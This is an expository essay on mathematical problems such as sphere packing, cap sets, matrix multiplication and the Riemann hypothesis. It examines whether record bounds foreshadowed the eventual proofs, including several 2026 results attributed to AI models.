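For every such function f, a packing with centres at least r apart has at most f(0)/f̂(0) centres per unit volume. The proof is short when the centres form a lattice. Let D be the number of centres per unit volume. The Poisson summation formula equates the sum of f over the lattice with D times the sum of f̂ over the dual lattice. On the left, every term except f(0) is at most 0, so the sum is at most f(0). On the right, no term is negative, so the total is at least D × f̂(0). Hence D is at most f(0)/f̂(0).

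In one dimension, a function shaped like a tent solves the problem exactly. Let f(x) be 1 − |x| for x between −1 and 1, and 0 elsewhere. Its Fourier transform is (sin πt/πt)², which is never negative, and f(0) and f̂(0) are both 1. Centres at least 1 apart can therefore have a density of at most one per unit length, and placing them at the integers achieves this.

The proof also shows that a function gives an exact answer only if all the discarded terms are 0. So f must vanish at every lattice point except the origin, and f̂ at every point of the dual lattice except the origin. The tent and its transform do this at every whole number except 0. E₈ is its own dual, so both f and f̂ must vanish at all its nonzero distances, which are √2, √4, √6 and so on. Because of the sign conditions, they can only touch 0 at these distances without crossing it, except that f crosses at √2.

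Cohn and Elkies searched for good functions numerically. In 8 dimensions their bound was about one part in a million above the density of E₈, and in 24 dimensions about 0.07% above that of the Leech lattice. Cohn wrote in *New upper bounds on sphere packings II* (2002) that the bounds "seem to be sharp in dimensions 8 and 24". Such close agreement would be a remarkable coincidence if no function gave a bound exactly equal to the lattice's density. Later work supported this view. *Upper bounds for packings of spheres of several radii* (2012) improves the bound in several other dimensions by adding constraints, but not in dimension 8, where its authors expected no improvement because they believed the bound was already optimal.

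More computation could not have finished the proof, however. Cohn and Elkies used polynomials multiplied by a bell-shaped curve, and these functions have only finitely many zeros along a line from the origin. The exact function must have infinitely many, so a better approximation would have brought the bound closer to the density of E₈ without reaching it.

In March 2016 Maryna Viazovska found the exact function for 8 dimensions. She built it from two parts, one that the Fourier transform leaves unchanged and one whose sign it reverses. Each part is sin²(π|x|²/2) times an integral. The sine factor touches 0 without crossing it whenever |x|² is an even number, which gives all the required zeros. The integrals cancel the zero at the origin and make f cross 0 at √2. Viazovska constructed them from modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions of a complex variable, and this symmetry determines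 how the two parts behave under the Fourier transform. Within a week she, Cohn, Kumar, Miller and Radchenko had adapted the method to the Leech lattice.

In most other dimensions, the same kind of bound is far from solving the problem. In three dimensions, the 2012 paper gives a bound of 0.18616 centres per unit volume for balls of radius 1, while the true maximum is 0.17678. *Dual Linear Programming Bounds for Sphere Packing via Discrete Reductions* (2022) defines the bound as the best value over all permitted functions, so the method cannot remove this 5.3% excess. The extra constraints in the 2012 paper reduce the excess only to 4.4%.

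Cohn and Elkies's method gave the best upper bounds known in every dimension from 4 to 36 when it appeared. In *Sphere packing bounds via spherical codes*, Cohn and Zhao (2012) proved that the method is always at least as strong as the approach that then held the record from 115 dimensions upward. But the gap between the upper and lower bounds known at the time grew exponentially with the dimension, so holding the record did not mean that a solution was near. In 8 and 24 dimensions, a solution seemed near because the upper bound nearly matched the density of a known packing.

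### How the three cases compare

In each case, mathematicians could describe much of what a proof would need before they had one. Weak Goldbach needed a threshold that a computer check could reach. For Kakeya, Katz and Tao had a plan and knew which step was missing, and for E₈, mathematicians had a list of zeros. They have no such description for prime gaps, since the parity barrier stops the present method at 6.

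The numbers played different roles in the final proofs. Helfgott had to lower C itself to the endpoint. Viazovska used the theorem behind the packing bounds, but none of the approximate functions that had produced the numbers. The streamlined Kakeya proof doesn't depend on any of the earlier exponents.

The numbers also differed as evidence before the proofs were found. The upper and lower bounds for packing nearly coincided, which justified a strong expectation that an exact solution existed but did not indicate that the proof would take another 13 years. The two numbers for weak Goldbach were also moving toward each other, but around 2000 the theoretical threshold was still about 10^1,346 and the computational limit was no more than about 10^27. The exponent alone showed almost no progress on the Kakeya conjecture between 1995 and 2025, even though Katz, Tao, Guth and others were developing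 much of what the proof would use.

In all three cases, the work behind the records led to the proof, so these cases cannot show how often that happens. Other conjectures were proved by methods that made the records irrelevant.

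## When was a conjecture settled by a different route?

The cap set problem concerns points with n coordinates, each equal to 0, 1 or 2, with arithmetic modulo 3. Every line in this space has exactly three points, and a cap set is a set of points that contains no complete line. The card game Set is the case n = 4. Each of its 81 cards is a point whose four coordinates are number, colour, shading and shape. The winning triples are the lines, and the largest collection without one has 20 cards.

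The whole space has 3^n points. Mathematicians wanted to know whether there is a number c below 3 such that every cap set has at most about c^n points. They had no consensus on the answer before 2016, according to *On large subsets of F_q^n with no three-term arithmetic progression* (Ellenberg and Gijswijt, 2016).

### Cap sets

Brown and Buhler proved in 1982 that the largest cap set fills a vanishing share of the space as n grows. Meshulam proved in 1995 that this share is at most a constant times 1/n. He used Fourier analysis to show that a cap set filling a fraction δ of the space fills a larger fraction, at least about δ + cδ² for some constant c, of some subspace with one dimension fewer. Moving to that subspace lowers 1/δ by about c, and the argument can be repeated there. If 1/δ were much smaller than cn at the start, the fraction would pass 100% before the dimensions ran out, which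 is impossible.

The next improvement did not come until Bateman and Katz (2011) replaced 1/n with 1/n^(1+ε), for some unspecified positive ε, in *New Bounds on cap sets*. They separated cap sets that become much denser on a smaller subspace from those that do not, and developed a detailed structural theory for the second kind. The bound still allowed cap sets to grow faster than 2.99^n, so the main question remained open.

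In May 2016 Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach used polynomials to solve the corresponding problem for coordinates modulo 4, in *Progression-free sets in Z_4^n are exponentially small*. Within weeks Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt had independently adapted the method to cap sets. Their joint paper, only a few pages long, proves that a cap set has fewer than 2.756^n points when n is large.

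The proof relies on the fact that three distinct points form a line exactly when they add up to zero in every coordinate. It uses polynomials in n variables whose exponents are all 0, 1 or 2. There are 3^n such monomials, one for each point in the space. Let m(d) be the number with total degree at most d, let A be a cap set, and let −A be the set of negatives of its points.

1. Consider the polynomials of degree at most 4n/3 that are zero everywhere outside −A. They have m(4n/3) coefficients and must satisfy 3^n − |A| linear conditions, so they form a space of dimension at least m(4n/3) − 3^n + |A|. Some polynomial P in this space is nonzero at no fewer points than that dimension.
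2. Make a table with a row and a column for every point of A, and put P(a + b) in row a and column b. If a and b are different, a + b cannot be in −A, because then A would contain a line. So P(a + b) is zero, and only the diagonal entries P(2a), which equal P(−a), can be nonzero.
3. Expand P(x + y) into products of a monomial in x and a monomial in y. The total degree is at most 4n/3, so one of the two monomials has degree at most 2n/3. Grouping the terms by that monomial writes the table as a sum of at most 2m(2n/3) simpler tables, in each of which every entry is a row factor times a column factor. By linear algebra, a sum of so few simple tables can have at most 2m(2n/3) nonzero entries if they all lie on the diagonal.

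The first step gives a lower bound on the number of points where P is nonzero, and the third gives an upper bound. Together they imply |A| ≤ 2m(2n/3) + 3^n − m(4n/3). Replacing each exponent e with 2 − e pairs the monomials of degree above 4n/3 with those of degree below 2n/3, so 3^n − m(4n/3) ≤ m(2n/3), and therefore |A| ≤ 3m(2n/3).

For n = 6, there are 168 monomials of degree at most 4, so a cap set has at most 504 of the 729 points. The bound becomes much stronger as n grows, because a random monomial has degree n on average and the fraction with degree at most 2n/3 shrinks exponentially. Ignoring constant factors, Meshulam's theorem limits a cap set in 1,000 dimensions to a thousandth of the space, while the polynomial method limits it to about one part in 10³⁷.

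The polynomial arguments don't use the earlier bounds, and the survey *Recent progress on bounds for sets with no three terms* (2022) describes them as "completely disjoint" from the Fourier-analytic ones. The gain in 2011 was small because the Fourier argument was hard to improve, and its size was poor evidence of how hard the problem was. The exact growth rate remains a separate question. *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022) constructs cap sets with about 2.218^n points, still far below the upper bound.

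### Sums over primitive sets

The record for sums over primitive sets was much closer to the conjectured value. A primitive set is a set of whole numbers above 1 in which no number divides another. The primes form one, as do the numbers with exactly k prime factors, for any fixed k. Paul Erdős measured the size of such a set by adding 1/(a log a) over its members a. He conjectured that the primes give the largest sum, about 1.637, and Jared Duker Lichtman proved this in 2022.

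In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi made a related conjecture that if every member of a primitive set is at least x, the sum is at most 1 plus an error that vanishes as x grows. The 1 cannot be replaced by a smaller number, because the sums for the numbers with exactly k prime factors approach 1 as k grows. An argument Erdős published in 1935 implies the same statement with e^γ ≈ 1.781 in place of 1, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. Lichtman lowered this to about 1.399, which is 49% of the way from 1.781 to 1. He also tried to prove the conjecture but got stuck, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*.

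In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. The model's answer contained a proof of the full conjecture, but it was poorly written, and experts had to work out what it meant. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, including Price, Lichtman and Terence Tao, turned the idea into a short argument with an error of at most a constant divided by log x.

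The argument uses a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. Each step from a number n divides it by a prime power. For each power of a prime p that divides n, the probability of dividing by it is log p/log n. From 12, the process goes to 6 with probability log 2/log 12, or 28%, to 3 with the same probability, and to 4 with probability log 3/log 12, or 44%. The probabilities add up to 1 because log n is the sum of the logarithms of n's prime factors, counted with repetition.

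One version of the proof runs this process backwards. It starts at 1 and keeps multiplying by random prime powers, with probabilities chosen so that the chance of visiting n is very close to 1/(n log n) when n is large. Each number on the path divides all the later ones, so a path can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of visiting each member therefore add up to at most 1. If all the members are large, this total is almost exactly Erdős's sum.

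Alexeev and colleagues explain that much of the earlier work was held back by implicitly using a different chain, in which one always removes the largest prime factor, so that 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. With that chain, the same argument gives a limit of 1.781, as in 1935. The argument then also applies to a larger class of sets, those in which removing largest prime factors never leads from one member to another. The set {3, 6} is in this class because 6 leads to 2 and then 1, but it is not primitive because 3 divides 6. For this larger class, 1.781 is the best possible limit. Lichtman had improved on it for primitive sets by using more information, but the new chain gives 1 without that information.

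Tao told Scientific American that the people who had worked on the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Heise's *Creative solution* reports that Tao thinks the usual first step, translating the problem into a continuous setting, was not the best one, while the AI kept working with whole numbers. Nothing about the 1.399 record suggested that a better first step existed.

Tao also warned about survivorship bias. People run AI models on Erdős problems thousands of times and report mainly the successes. This case therefore shows that experts can miss an easy route to a solution, but not how often they do.

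### The zeros before the autumn of 2026

The records for the Riemann hypothesis were older and more varied. Besides the proportion of zeros on the critical line, number theorists worked on two other measures. One was the zero-free region, a part of the complex plane where the zeta function is proven to have no zeros. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the critical line, so showing that none has a real part above 1/2 would prove the hypothesis.

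In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin each proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1, which was enough to prove the prime number theorem. Three years later de la Vallée Poussin excluded real parts above 1 − c/log t for zeros at height t, where c is a positive constant. Vinogradov and Korobov widened the region in 1958 for very large t, and others improved the constants. In 2015 Mossinghoff and Trudgian proved de la Vallée Poussin's form of the region with c = 1/5.573412. This excludes real parts above 0.9961 at height 10²⁰, but only those above 0.9992 at height 10¹⁰⁰. All these regions narrow toward zero width as t grows, so the fraction of the distance from 1 to 1/2 that they exclude at every height is zero.

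Zero-density estimates instead allow zeros to the right of the critical line but limit how many there can be. Let N(σ, T) be the number of zeros with real part at least σ and height at most T. In 1940 Albert Ingham bounded it by roughly T to the power 3(1 − σ)/(2 − σ), and in 1972 Martin Huxley obtained a better bound for σ above 3/4. At σ = 3/4, both give T^0.6. Nobody substantially improved Ingham's bound for σ between 7/10 and 3/4 until Guth and Maynard (2024), in *New large value estimates for Dirichlet polynomials*, lowered the exponent, which is now 5/9 at σ = 3/4. For T = 10¹⁸, this lowers the bound at σ = 3/4 from about 63 billion zeros to 10 billion, ignoring smaller factors.

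A zero off the line forces certain finite sums of terms bₙ × n^(it) to be unusually large at its height t, so a bound on how often such sums are large gives a bound on the number of these zeros. Guth and Maynard put the numbers n^(it) into a matrix with one row for each height where the sum is large and one column for each n. If there are many such heights, the matrix must stretch some vector by a large factor. They bounded this factor using a sum over triples of heights. Their estimate works well unless many pairs of heights add up to nearly the same total, and in that case an older theorem of Roger Heath-Brown is strong enough to help.

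The new estimate gives a single bound of T^(A(1 − σ)) for all σ, with A = 30/13, or about 2.31, compared with Huxley's 2.4. A smaller A guarantees primes in shorter intervals. Near x = 10³⁰, Huxley's value guarantees about the expected number of primes in intervals longer than roughly 10^17.5, and the new value does so in intervals longer than roughly 10¹⁷. With A = 2 the length would be roughly 10¹⁵, the same as under the Riemann hypothesis. That makes 2 a natural target for A, and the 2024 result covered 23% of the distance to it from 2.4. But reaching A = 2 would not prove the hypothesis, because the estimate would still allow infinitely many zeros off the critical line.

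Few people were trying to prove it directly as of May 2026 (Howlett, 2026, *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery*).

### The proof of November 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which gave the first zero-free strip of fixed width. The theorem also covers Dirichlet L-functions. It closed a quarter of the distance from 1 to 1/2, and Levent Alpöge and Claude closed the remaining three quarters six weeks later.

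A different OpenAI result seems to have been more useful to Alpöge. Shepherd (2026) recounts in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* that the company also proved that month that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical real zeros of Dirichlet L-functions very close to 1, do not exist. The bound of 7/8 already excludes them, so the second proof did not improve the record. But Alpöge recognised OpenAI's argument as a form of a method that Sergei Stepanov had used for function fields, with one important ingredient missing.

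In the function field setting, polynomials over a finite number system replace whole numbers, and the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis limits how many points a curve can have. André Weil proved this analogue in the 1940s, and Stepanov found a more elementary argument around 1969. He constructed an auxiliary function that is zero with high multiplicity at every point of the curve, meaning that many of its derivatives are also zero there. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if it has a zero of multiplicity m at each of N points, then N is at most D/m. A large m makes this bound accurate.

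The missing ingredient was multiplicity, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers because one cannot differentiate them. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge describes his proof as a descendant of Stepanov's and credits Claude with the decisive idea. Claude proposed imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn highly symmetric functions on one group into highly symmetric functions on another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X steps.

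*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The first and hardest gives an upper bound, only slightly larger than √x, for certain combinations of sums over primes after subtracting their expected values. The bound holds throughout the range from Y to Y^(3/2) for arbitrarily large Y. The second stage shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would contradict this bound. A zero with real part 0.8, for example, would make such a sum swing up and down by about x^0.8, so an upper bound alone is enough. The third stage uses symmetry to exclude zeros to the left of the line.

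The main tools in this summary are theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory, a branch of algebraic number theory. None of the earlier zero-free regions or zero-density estimates appear in it, but they could still occur in smaller steps, since the original Lean proof has about 17 million lines. Rubinstein's published working guide includes a census of the earlier results the Lean proof uses, where this can be checked.

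Simplified versions are already appearing. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short argument that deduces the hypothesis from a one-sided average, but it does not derive the key arithmetic bound. The argument uses a version of the large sieve, an inequality that is also a standard tool for zero-density estimates. So at least one account of the proof shares a technique with the older work, though it does not start from the older numbers.

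The bound of 7/8 came only weeks before the full proof, but Alpöge saw a different argument as a forerunner of his own. That argument had a weaker conclusion, so it would not have appeared in a table of records.

### Why the bound on prime gaps did not move

The November proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but the bound on H1 stayed at 182. For each divisor q, the hypothesis limits the error in the number of primes up to x with a given remainder to about √x × log x. For the sieve to work, the errors for all q up to Q must add up to somewhat less than x. If each error is about √x, the sum is about Q√x, so Q can only reach about √x. This is a level of distribution of 1/2, which the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem already gives.

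For individual divisors near √x, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. For x = 10²⁴ and a prime q near 10¹², about 18 billion primes up to x should leave each nonzero remainder when divided by q. The hypothesis allows an error of about 55 trillion, roughly 3,000 times that count.

Number theorists expect the true errors to be much smaller. The error for one remainder is an average of contributions from about q different L-functions, and the hypothesis limits each contribution to about √x. If the contributions behaved like independent random numbers, they would largely cancel, and the average would be smaller by a factor of about √q. The level of distribution would then rise to 1, as in the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture. But the generalised Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of each L-function separately, so it does not imply this cancellation.

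The estimates behind the 2026 records go slightly past √x by using cancellation for special divisors. Proving one of the most famous conjectures about primes therefore did not bring the twin prime conjecture closer by this route.

### What the bypassed results were still good for

The older method for cap sets remained valuable because it also works for whole numbers, where the corresponding problem is to find the largest set of numbers up to N with no three equally spaced members. Felix Behrend showed in 1946 that such sets can have more than N^(1−ε) members for any positive ε, once N is large. This rules out a bound like the one for cap sets, which is the size of the space raised to a fixed power less than 1.

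In 2020 Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask proved that these sets have at most about N/(log N)^(1+c) members, for some positive c. This bound has the same form as Bateman and Katz's bound of 3^n/n^(1+ε) for cap sets, since n is proportional to the logarithm of 3^n. Bateman and Katz's bound had been obsolete for four years by then, but according to the 2022 survey, the ideas in their structural theory played a crucial part in the new result.

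Lichtman's paper with the bound of 1.399 also contains his proof that the primes have the largest sum among all primitive sets. It proposed a corrected version of a conjecture by Banks and Martin, which Alexeev and colleagues later proved using the Markov chain method that also improved on Lichtman's bound.

The results on zeros had served for decades as substitutes for the Riemann hypothesis. Huxley's theorem about primes in short intervals, for example, was available 54 years before the hypothesis was. Some applications did not need the full hypothesis. *The exceptional set of Goldbach numbers among polynomial values* (2026) studies which even values of polynomials might fail to be sums of two primes, and its proof requires only that the real parts of all the zeros be below 11/12, a condition that OpenAI's bound of 7/8 satisfies.

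The methods also extend beyond the functions that the November proof covers. *Zero density estimates for GL₂ automorphic L-functions* (2026) adapts Guth and Maynard's argument to a broader family and lowers an exponent from 8/3 to 5/2. Guth and Maynard's central theorem, about large sums, is useful in its own right because it applies to sums with any coefficients of size at most 1, including ones unrelated to the zeta function.

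## When did the numbers stall, or head for the wrong target?

From 1990 until August 2026, the best upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication fell only from 2.3755 to 2.3712. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2, and they measured progress by how far the bound was from 2. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that the true value is 9/4.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

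The standard way to multiply two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, n for each of the n² entries of the product. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be matrices, so the method also works recursively on larger matrices. A 4 × 4 product then takes 49 multiplications instead of 64, and an n × n product takes about n^2.81, because log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n that algorithms can approach. It is at least 2, since any algorithm must produce n² entries.

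| Year | Authors | Upper bound on ω |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.81 |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.48 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 |
| 2010 | Stothers | 2.3737 |
| 2014 | Le Gall | 2.372864 |
| 2020 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 2.372860 |
| 2022 | Duan, Wu and Zhou | 2.371866 |
| 2024 | Alman, Duan and four others | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 | a search using machine learning | 2.371177 |

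Strassen obtained his 1986 bound with a new technique, the laser method (Quanta Magazine, 2024). Every later bound in the table also uses it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2024) point this out for the period up to their own result in *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication*.

### The laser method and its limits

The method starts from a calculation that contains three small matrix products but needs few multiplications. Take numbers x₀, …, x_q and y₀, …, y_q. Compute x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀ for every i from 1 to q, and also x₁y₁ + … + x_q y_q. The three products are a number times a row, a column times a number, and a row times a column. Done separately, they take 3q multiplications. Coppersmith and Winograd needed only q + 2 for the whole calculation, with an error that can be made arbitrarily small. For bounding ω, such approximate algorithms are as good as exact ones.

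The three products share inputs and outputs, so they are not yet useful separately. However, one can nest the calculation in itself 3M times, with blocks in place of numbers. This takes (q + 2)^(3M) multiplications and produces many larger matrix products, one for each way of choosing a kind of product at every level. Choosing each kind M times gives a product of square matrices with q^M rows. Setting selected variables to zero can leave about (27/4)^M of these products, no two of which share a variable.

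Arnold Schönhage proved that if r multiplications are enough for p separate m × m products, then p × m^ω ≤ r. Here this gives q^ω ≤ 4(q + 2)³/27. With q = 8 the right-hand side is about 148.1, so ω is at most 2.404.

Coppersmith and Winograd added three terms to the calculation with no extra work, which lowered the bound to 2.387. They then grouped the levels in pairs and reached 2.3755. Later researchers used groups of four, eight and finally 32 levels, which made the numerical optimisation much harder. Going from eight levels to 32 changed the bound only in the seventh decimal place.

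In 2014 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall explained why by proving that this exact approach cannot give a bound below 2.3725, however many levels one groups together. Le Gall's record had already covered about 88% of the distance from 2.3755 to that limit. They also proved that a wide class of variants cannot go below 2.3078, so none of them can show that ω is 2.

Eight years later Ran Duan, Hongxun Wu and Renfei Zhou reached 2.371866, below the 2.3725 limit. The limit was a correct theorem, but it assumed a particular way of analysing grouped levels. Grouping merges small blocks of variables into large ones, and the older analysis kept only products that share no large block, even though products that share one don't conflict if they use different small blocks inside it. Duan, Wu and Zhou called the resulting waste a combination loss. They recovered part of it by letting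 products share large blocks in one of the three groups of variables (those of the two input matrices and of the output) but not in the other two.

So the limit of 2.3725 was informative about grouping more levels but provided little information about ω. Removing one assumption was enough to get below it, but only by 0.0006, and further work along the same lines had lowered the bound by another 0.0007 by August 2026.

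### From 2.371 to 9/4

According to Maier (2026), *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI reported an upper bound of 2.258 on the matrix multiplication exponent in late September 2026, and on 2 October it released a proof that the exponent is 9/4. At the average pace of improvement from Duan, Wu and Zhou's paper to August 2026, reaching 9/4 would have taken about 670 more years.

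The new proof starts from polynomials, as Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, explain. To multiply two polynomials with a coefficients each, one can evaluate both at 2a − 1 points, multiply the values and reconstruct the product. This takes only 2a − 1 multiplications, not counting multiplications by fixed constants. If one of the polynomials has a single coefficient, the product is just a number times a row, which is also a small matrix product. The proof breaks large polynomial products into pieces of this kind. Suppose several of them involve the same polynomial f, with a coefficients. Two conversions are then available:

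- Two products of f with polynomials of b coefficients give one product with b + 1 coefficients and one with b − 1.
- One product of f with a polynomial of 3b + a − 1 coefficients gives three products of size b. Two come from the lowest and highest b coefficients. The third fits in between, with the roles of the second polynomial and the output exchanged.

The pieces all share f, so the proof also needs a way to separate them, which Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, describe as a central ingredient. In the end, (2a − 1)^18 multiplications are enough for matrices with a^8 rows, apart from factors that do not affect the exponent. Therefore

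ω ≤ (18/8) × log(2a − 1)/log a,

and the right-hand side approaches 18/8 = 9/4 as a grows. It does so slowly. With a = 1,000 this formula gives only 2.48, and it beats the old record only once a passes about 390,000.

Xie notes in *What the Machine Invented* (2026) that OpenAI's argument establishes the bound without giving an algorithm. Rafael Pass gave an explicit algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026).

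The older limits did not rule out a bound of 9/4, because they concern a fixed starting calculation. A general version of them compares the number of multiplications a calculation uses with the number of independent multiplications it can replace. For a product of two polynomials with *a* coefficients each, the first number is 2*a* − 1 and the second is at least *a*, so the limit on ω is at most 2 × log(2*a* − 1)/log *a*. This is about 2.20 for *a* = 1,000, which is already below 9/4, and it approaches 2 as *a* grows.

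Amanov and colleagues therefore looked for a different limit and found one of exactly 9/4. They constructed a function that assigns a value to every calculation the proof can use, and none of the permitted conversions can increase this value. The function gives r separate multiplications the value r and an n × n matrix product the value n^(9/4), so any derivation of the product from those multiplications must have r ≥ n^(9/4), whatever the order of the steps. In October this was a limit of a method, like 2.3725. They noted that ω itself would be 9/4 if their function agreed with an invariant that no conversion of any kind can increase, but they did not know whether it did.

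On 24 November OpenAI proved by another route that no algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. Maier outlines the argument, which concerns tensor networks (small tables joined along shared indices) built to test whether all the words in a list are different. An algorithm with a lower exponent could be used to compress these networks repeatedly, until they were smaller than a separate theorem allows.

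The Lean proof establishes that ω = 9/4 over every field. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), Go Check Yourself reports that an independent rebuild of the proof passed two separate checkers. The audit adds a Lean proof that ordinary Boolean circuits also need more than linear size to test a list for repeated words.

### What the distance to 2 had measured

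In August 2026 the record was 0.371 above 2. No algorithm could ever have covered the part between 2 and 9/4, which is two thirds of that distance. Progress between 1990 and August 2026 was slow measured against either number, covering 1.2% of the distance from 2.3755 to 2 and 3.4% of the distance from 2.3755 to 9/4.

Maier suggests that the true value of ω explains why decades of methods stalled near 2.37. That seems at most half right, because the true value explains why nobody reached 2, but the record was still 0.12 above what algorithms can achieve. The limits of the laser method better explain the stall at 2.37. It would also have been wrong to infer from the stall that ω was about 2.37.

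The evidence that ω = 2 had always been thin. Chris Umans, who works on the problem, told Quanta Magazine (2021), "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful." Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω = 2, though he saw no strong argument either way. In 2016, Umans and others had already used the new bound on cap sets to show that a whole class of constructions from groups could not prove that ω = 2.

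There was also almost no progress on lower bounds, which could have shown that the target was wrong. The best were constant multiples of n², such as 2.5n², and a constant factor does not change the exponent. Aaronson had expected that proving any lower bound above 2 on the exponent would be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science.

Some rectangular matrices can be multiplied at the hoped-for speed. Amanov and colleagues show how to multiply an n × √n matrix by a √n × n matrix in about n² steps, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any positive power of n. The laser method had reached this speed only for inner dimensions up to about n^0.32.

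The proofs of 9/4 still rely on theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s and on Schönhage's theorem, and Doğan and colleagues' version also uses a notion from Coppersmith and Winograd. Neither proof's outline uses the numerical gains made after 1990.

### Union-closed sets

A family of sets is union-closed if the union of any two of its members is also a member. In 1979 Péter Frankl conjectured that every finite union-closed family, apart from the one containing only the empty set, has an element that lies in at least half of the sets. No larger fraction would work, because in the family of all subsets of a finite set, every element lies in exactly half of the sets. For more than 40 years nobody could prove the conjecture with any fixed positive fraction in place of one half.

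Then, in November 2022, Justin Gilmer proved it with 1%. *Entropy methods in combinatorics* (2026) outlines his argument, which uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random choice is. He picks two members A and B of the family independently, with all members equally likely. Equal probabilities give the maximum entropy, and A ∪ B is also a member of the family, so its entropy is at most that of A. Gilmer showed that if every element were in fewer than 1% of the sets, A ∪ B would have higher entropy than A, which is a contradiction.

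Looking at a single element shows where the method stops working. If A and B each contain it independently with probability 30%, then A ∪ B contains it with probability 51%. That is close to a fair coin toss, so the entropy rises from 0.88 bits to nearly 1. If the probability is 40% instead, the union contains the element 64% of the time, and the entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.94 bits. For a general probability p, the two entropies are equal when 2p − p² = 1 − p, which gives p = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382.

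In a real family the elements are not independent, so the proof reveals them one at a time and needs an inequality that accounts for those already revealed. Gilmer used a rough inequality. Within about a week, papers by Alweiss, Huang and Sellke, by Chase and Lovett, and by Sawin raised the constant to about 0.382.

Zachary Chase and Shachar Lovett also found an example showing that the argument can't get past about 38.2%. From n elements, form a family of all sets that contain slightly more than 38.2% of them and all sets that contain at least 61.8%. With a suitable margin above 38.2%, the smaller sets vastly outnumber the larger ones, so each element lies in only about 38.2% of the family. The union of two random smaller sets almost always contains slightly more than 61.8% of the elements, so it belongs to the family. The family is not union-closed, because some pairs overlap too much,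 but the share of such pairs approaches zero as n grows. An argument that uses only the union of two independent random members therefore applies to this family as well as to union-closed ones.

As with the Heisenberg example for Kakeya sets, this showed what a better proof would have to use. Sawin proposed choosing A and B so that they depend on each other, and several authors followed this up. By 2023 Jingbo Liu had reached 0.382709, only 0.6% of the way from 0.382 to 1/2. *Beyond Liu's 0.382709 threshold for the union-closed sets conjecture* improved on that value in October 2026.

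On a linear scale, Gilmer's theorem covered 2% of the distance from 0 to 1/2, and the improvements over the following week covered another 74%. Yet nobody had managed Gilmer's step in four decades, while the larger gain came from sharpening one inequality in his proof. The conjecture appears to still be open as of early December 2026, so progress has in fact stalled. The example explains why it stalled at 0.382 but gives no reason to think that 0.382 is the true value.

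### Unit distances

The unit distance problem is to find the greatest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly 1 apart. Paul Erdős posed it in 1946 and gave a construction based on square grids. In a large grid with spacing 1, each point far from the edge has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and the signs and order can vary. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances, giving about 8n pairs. Using 1,105 in place of 65 doubles the number of neighbours to 32. With ever larger grids and well-chosen numbers, the count per point grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for every positive ε, the maximum is at most n^(1+ε) once n is large.

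The upper bound was much higher. In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved that the number of pairs is at most a constant times n^(4/3). László Székely later found a short proof:

1. Draw a circle of radius 1 around each of the n points. If there are u unit distances, the points lie on these circles 2u times in total, which divides the circles into about 2u arcs.
2. Treat the arcs as the edges of a graph. Two circles cross at most twice, so the drawing has at most n² crossings.
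3. A graph with n vertices and many more than n edges must have at least about u³/n² crossings when it has about u edges. So u³/n² is at most about n², and u is at most about n^(4/3).

This proof uses very little about circles. Pavel Valtr found another way to measure distance in the plane, with rounded shapes in place of circles, that allows n points to have about n^(4/3) unit distances. Any improvement to the bound therefore has to use a property of true circles that Valtr's shapes lack. This was a good reason for the upper bound to be stuck, and it was compatible with the belief that grids were essentially optimal.

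In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. OpenAI describes an infinite family of sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances for some fixed positive δ, which exceeds the number in the grids by a factor of a fixed power of n. External mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that mathematicians substantially improved the construction within weeks.

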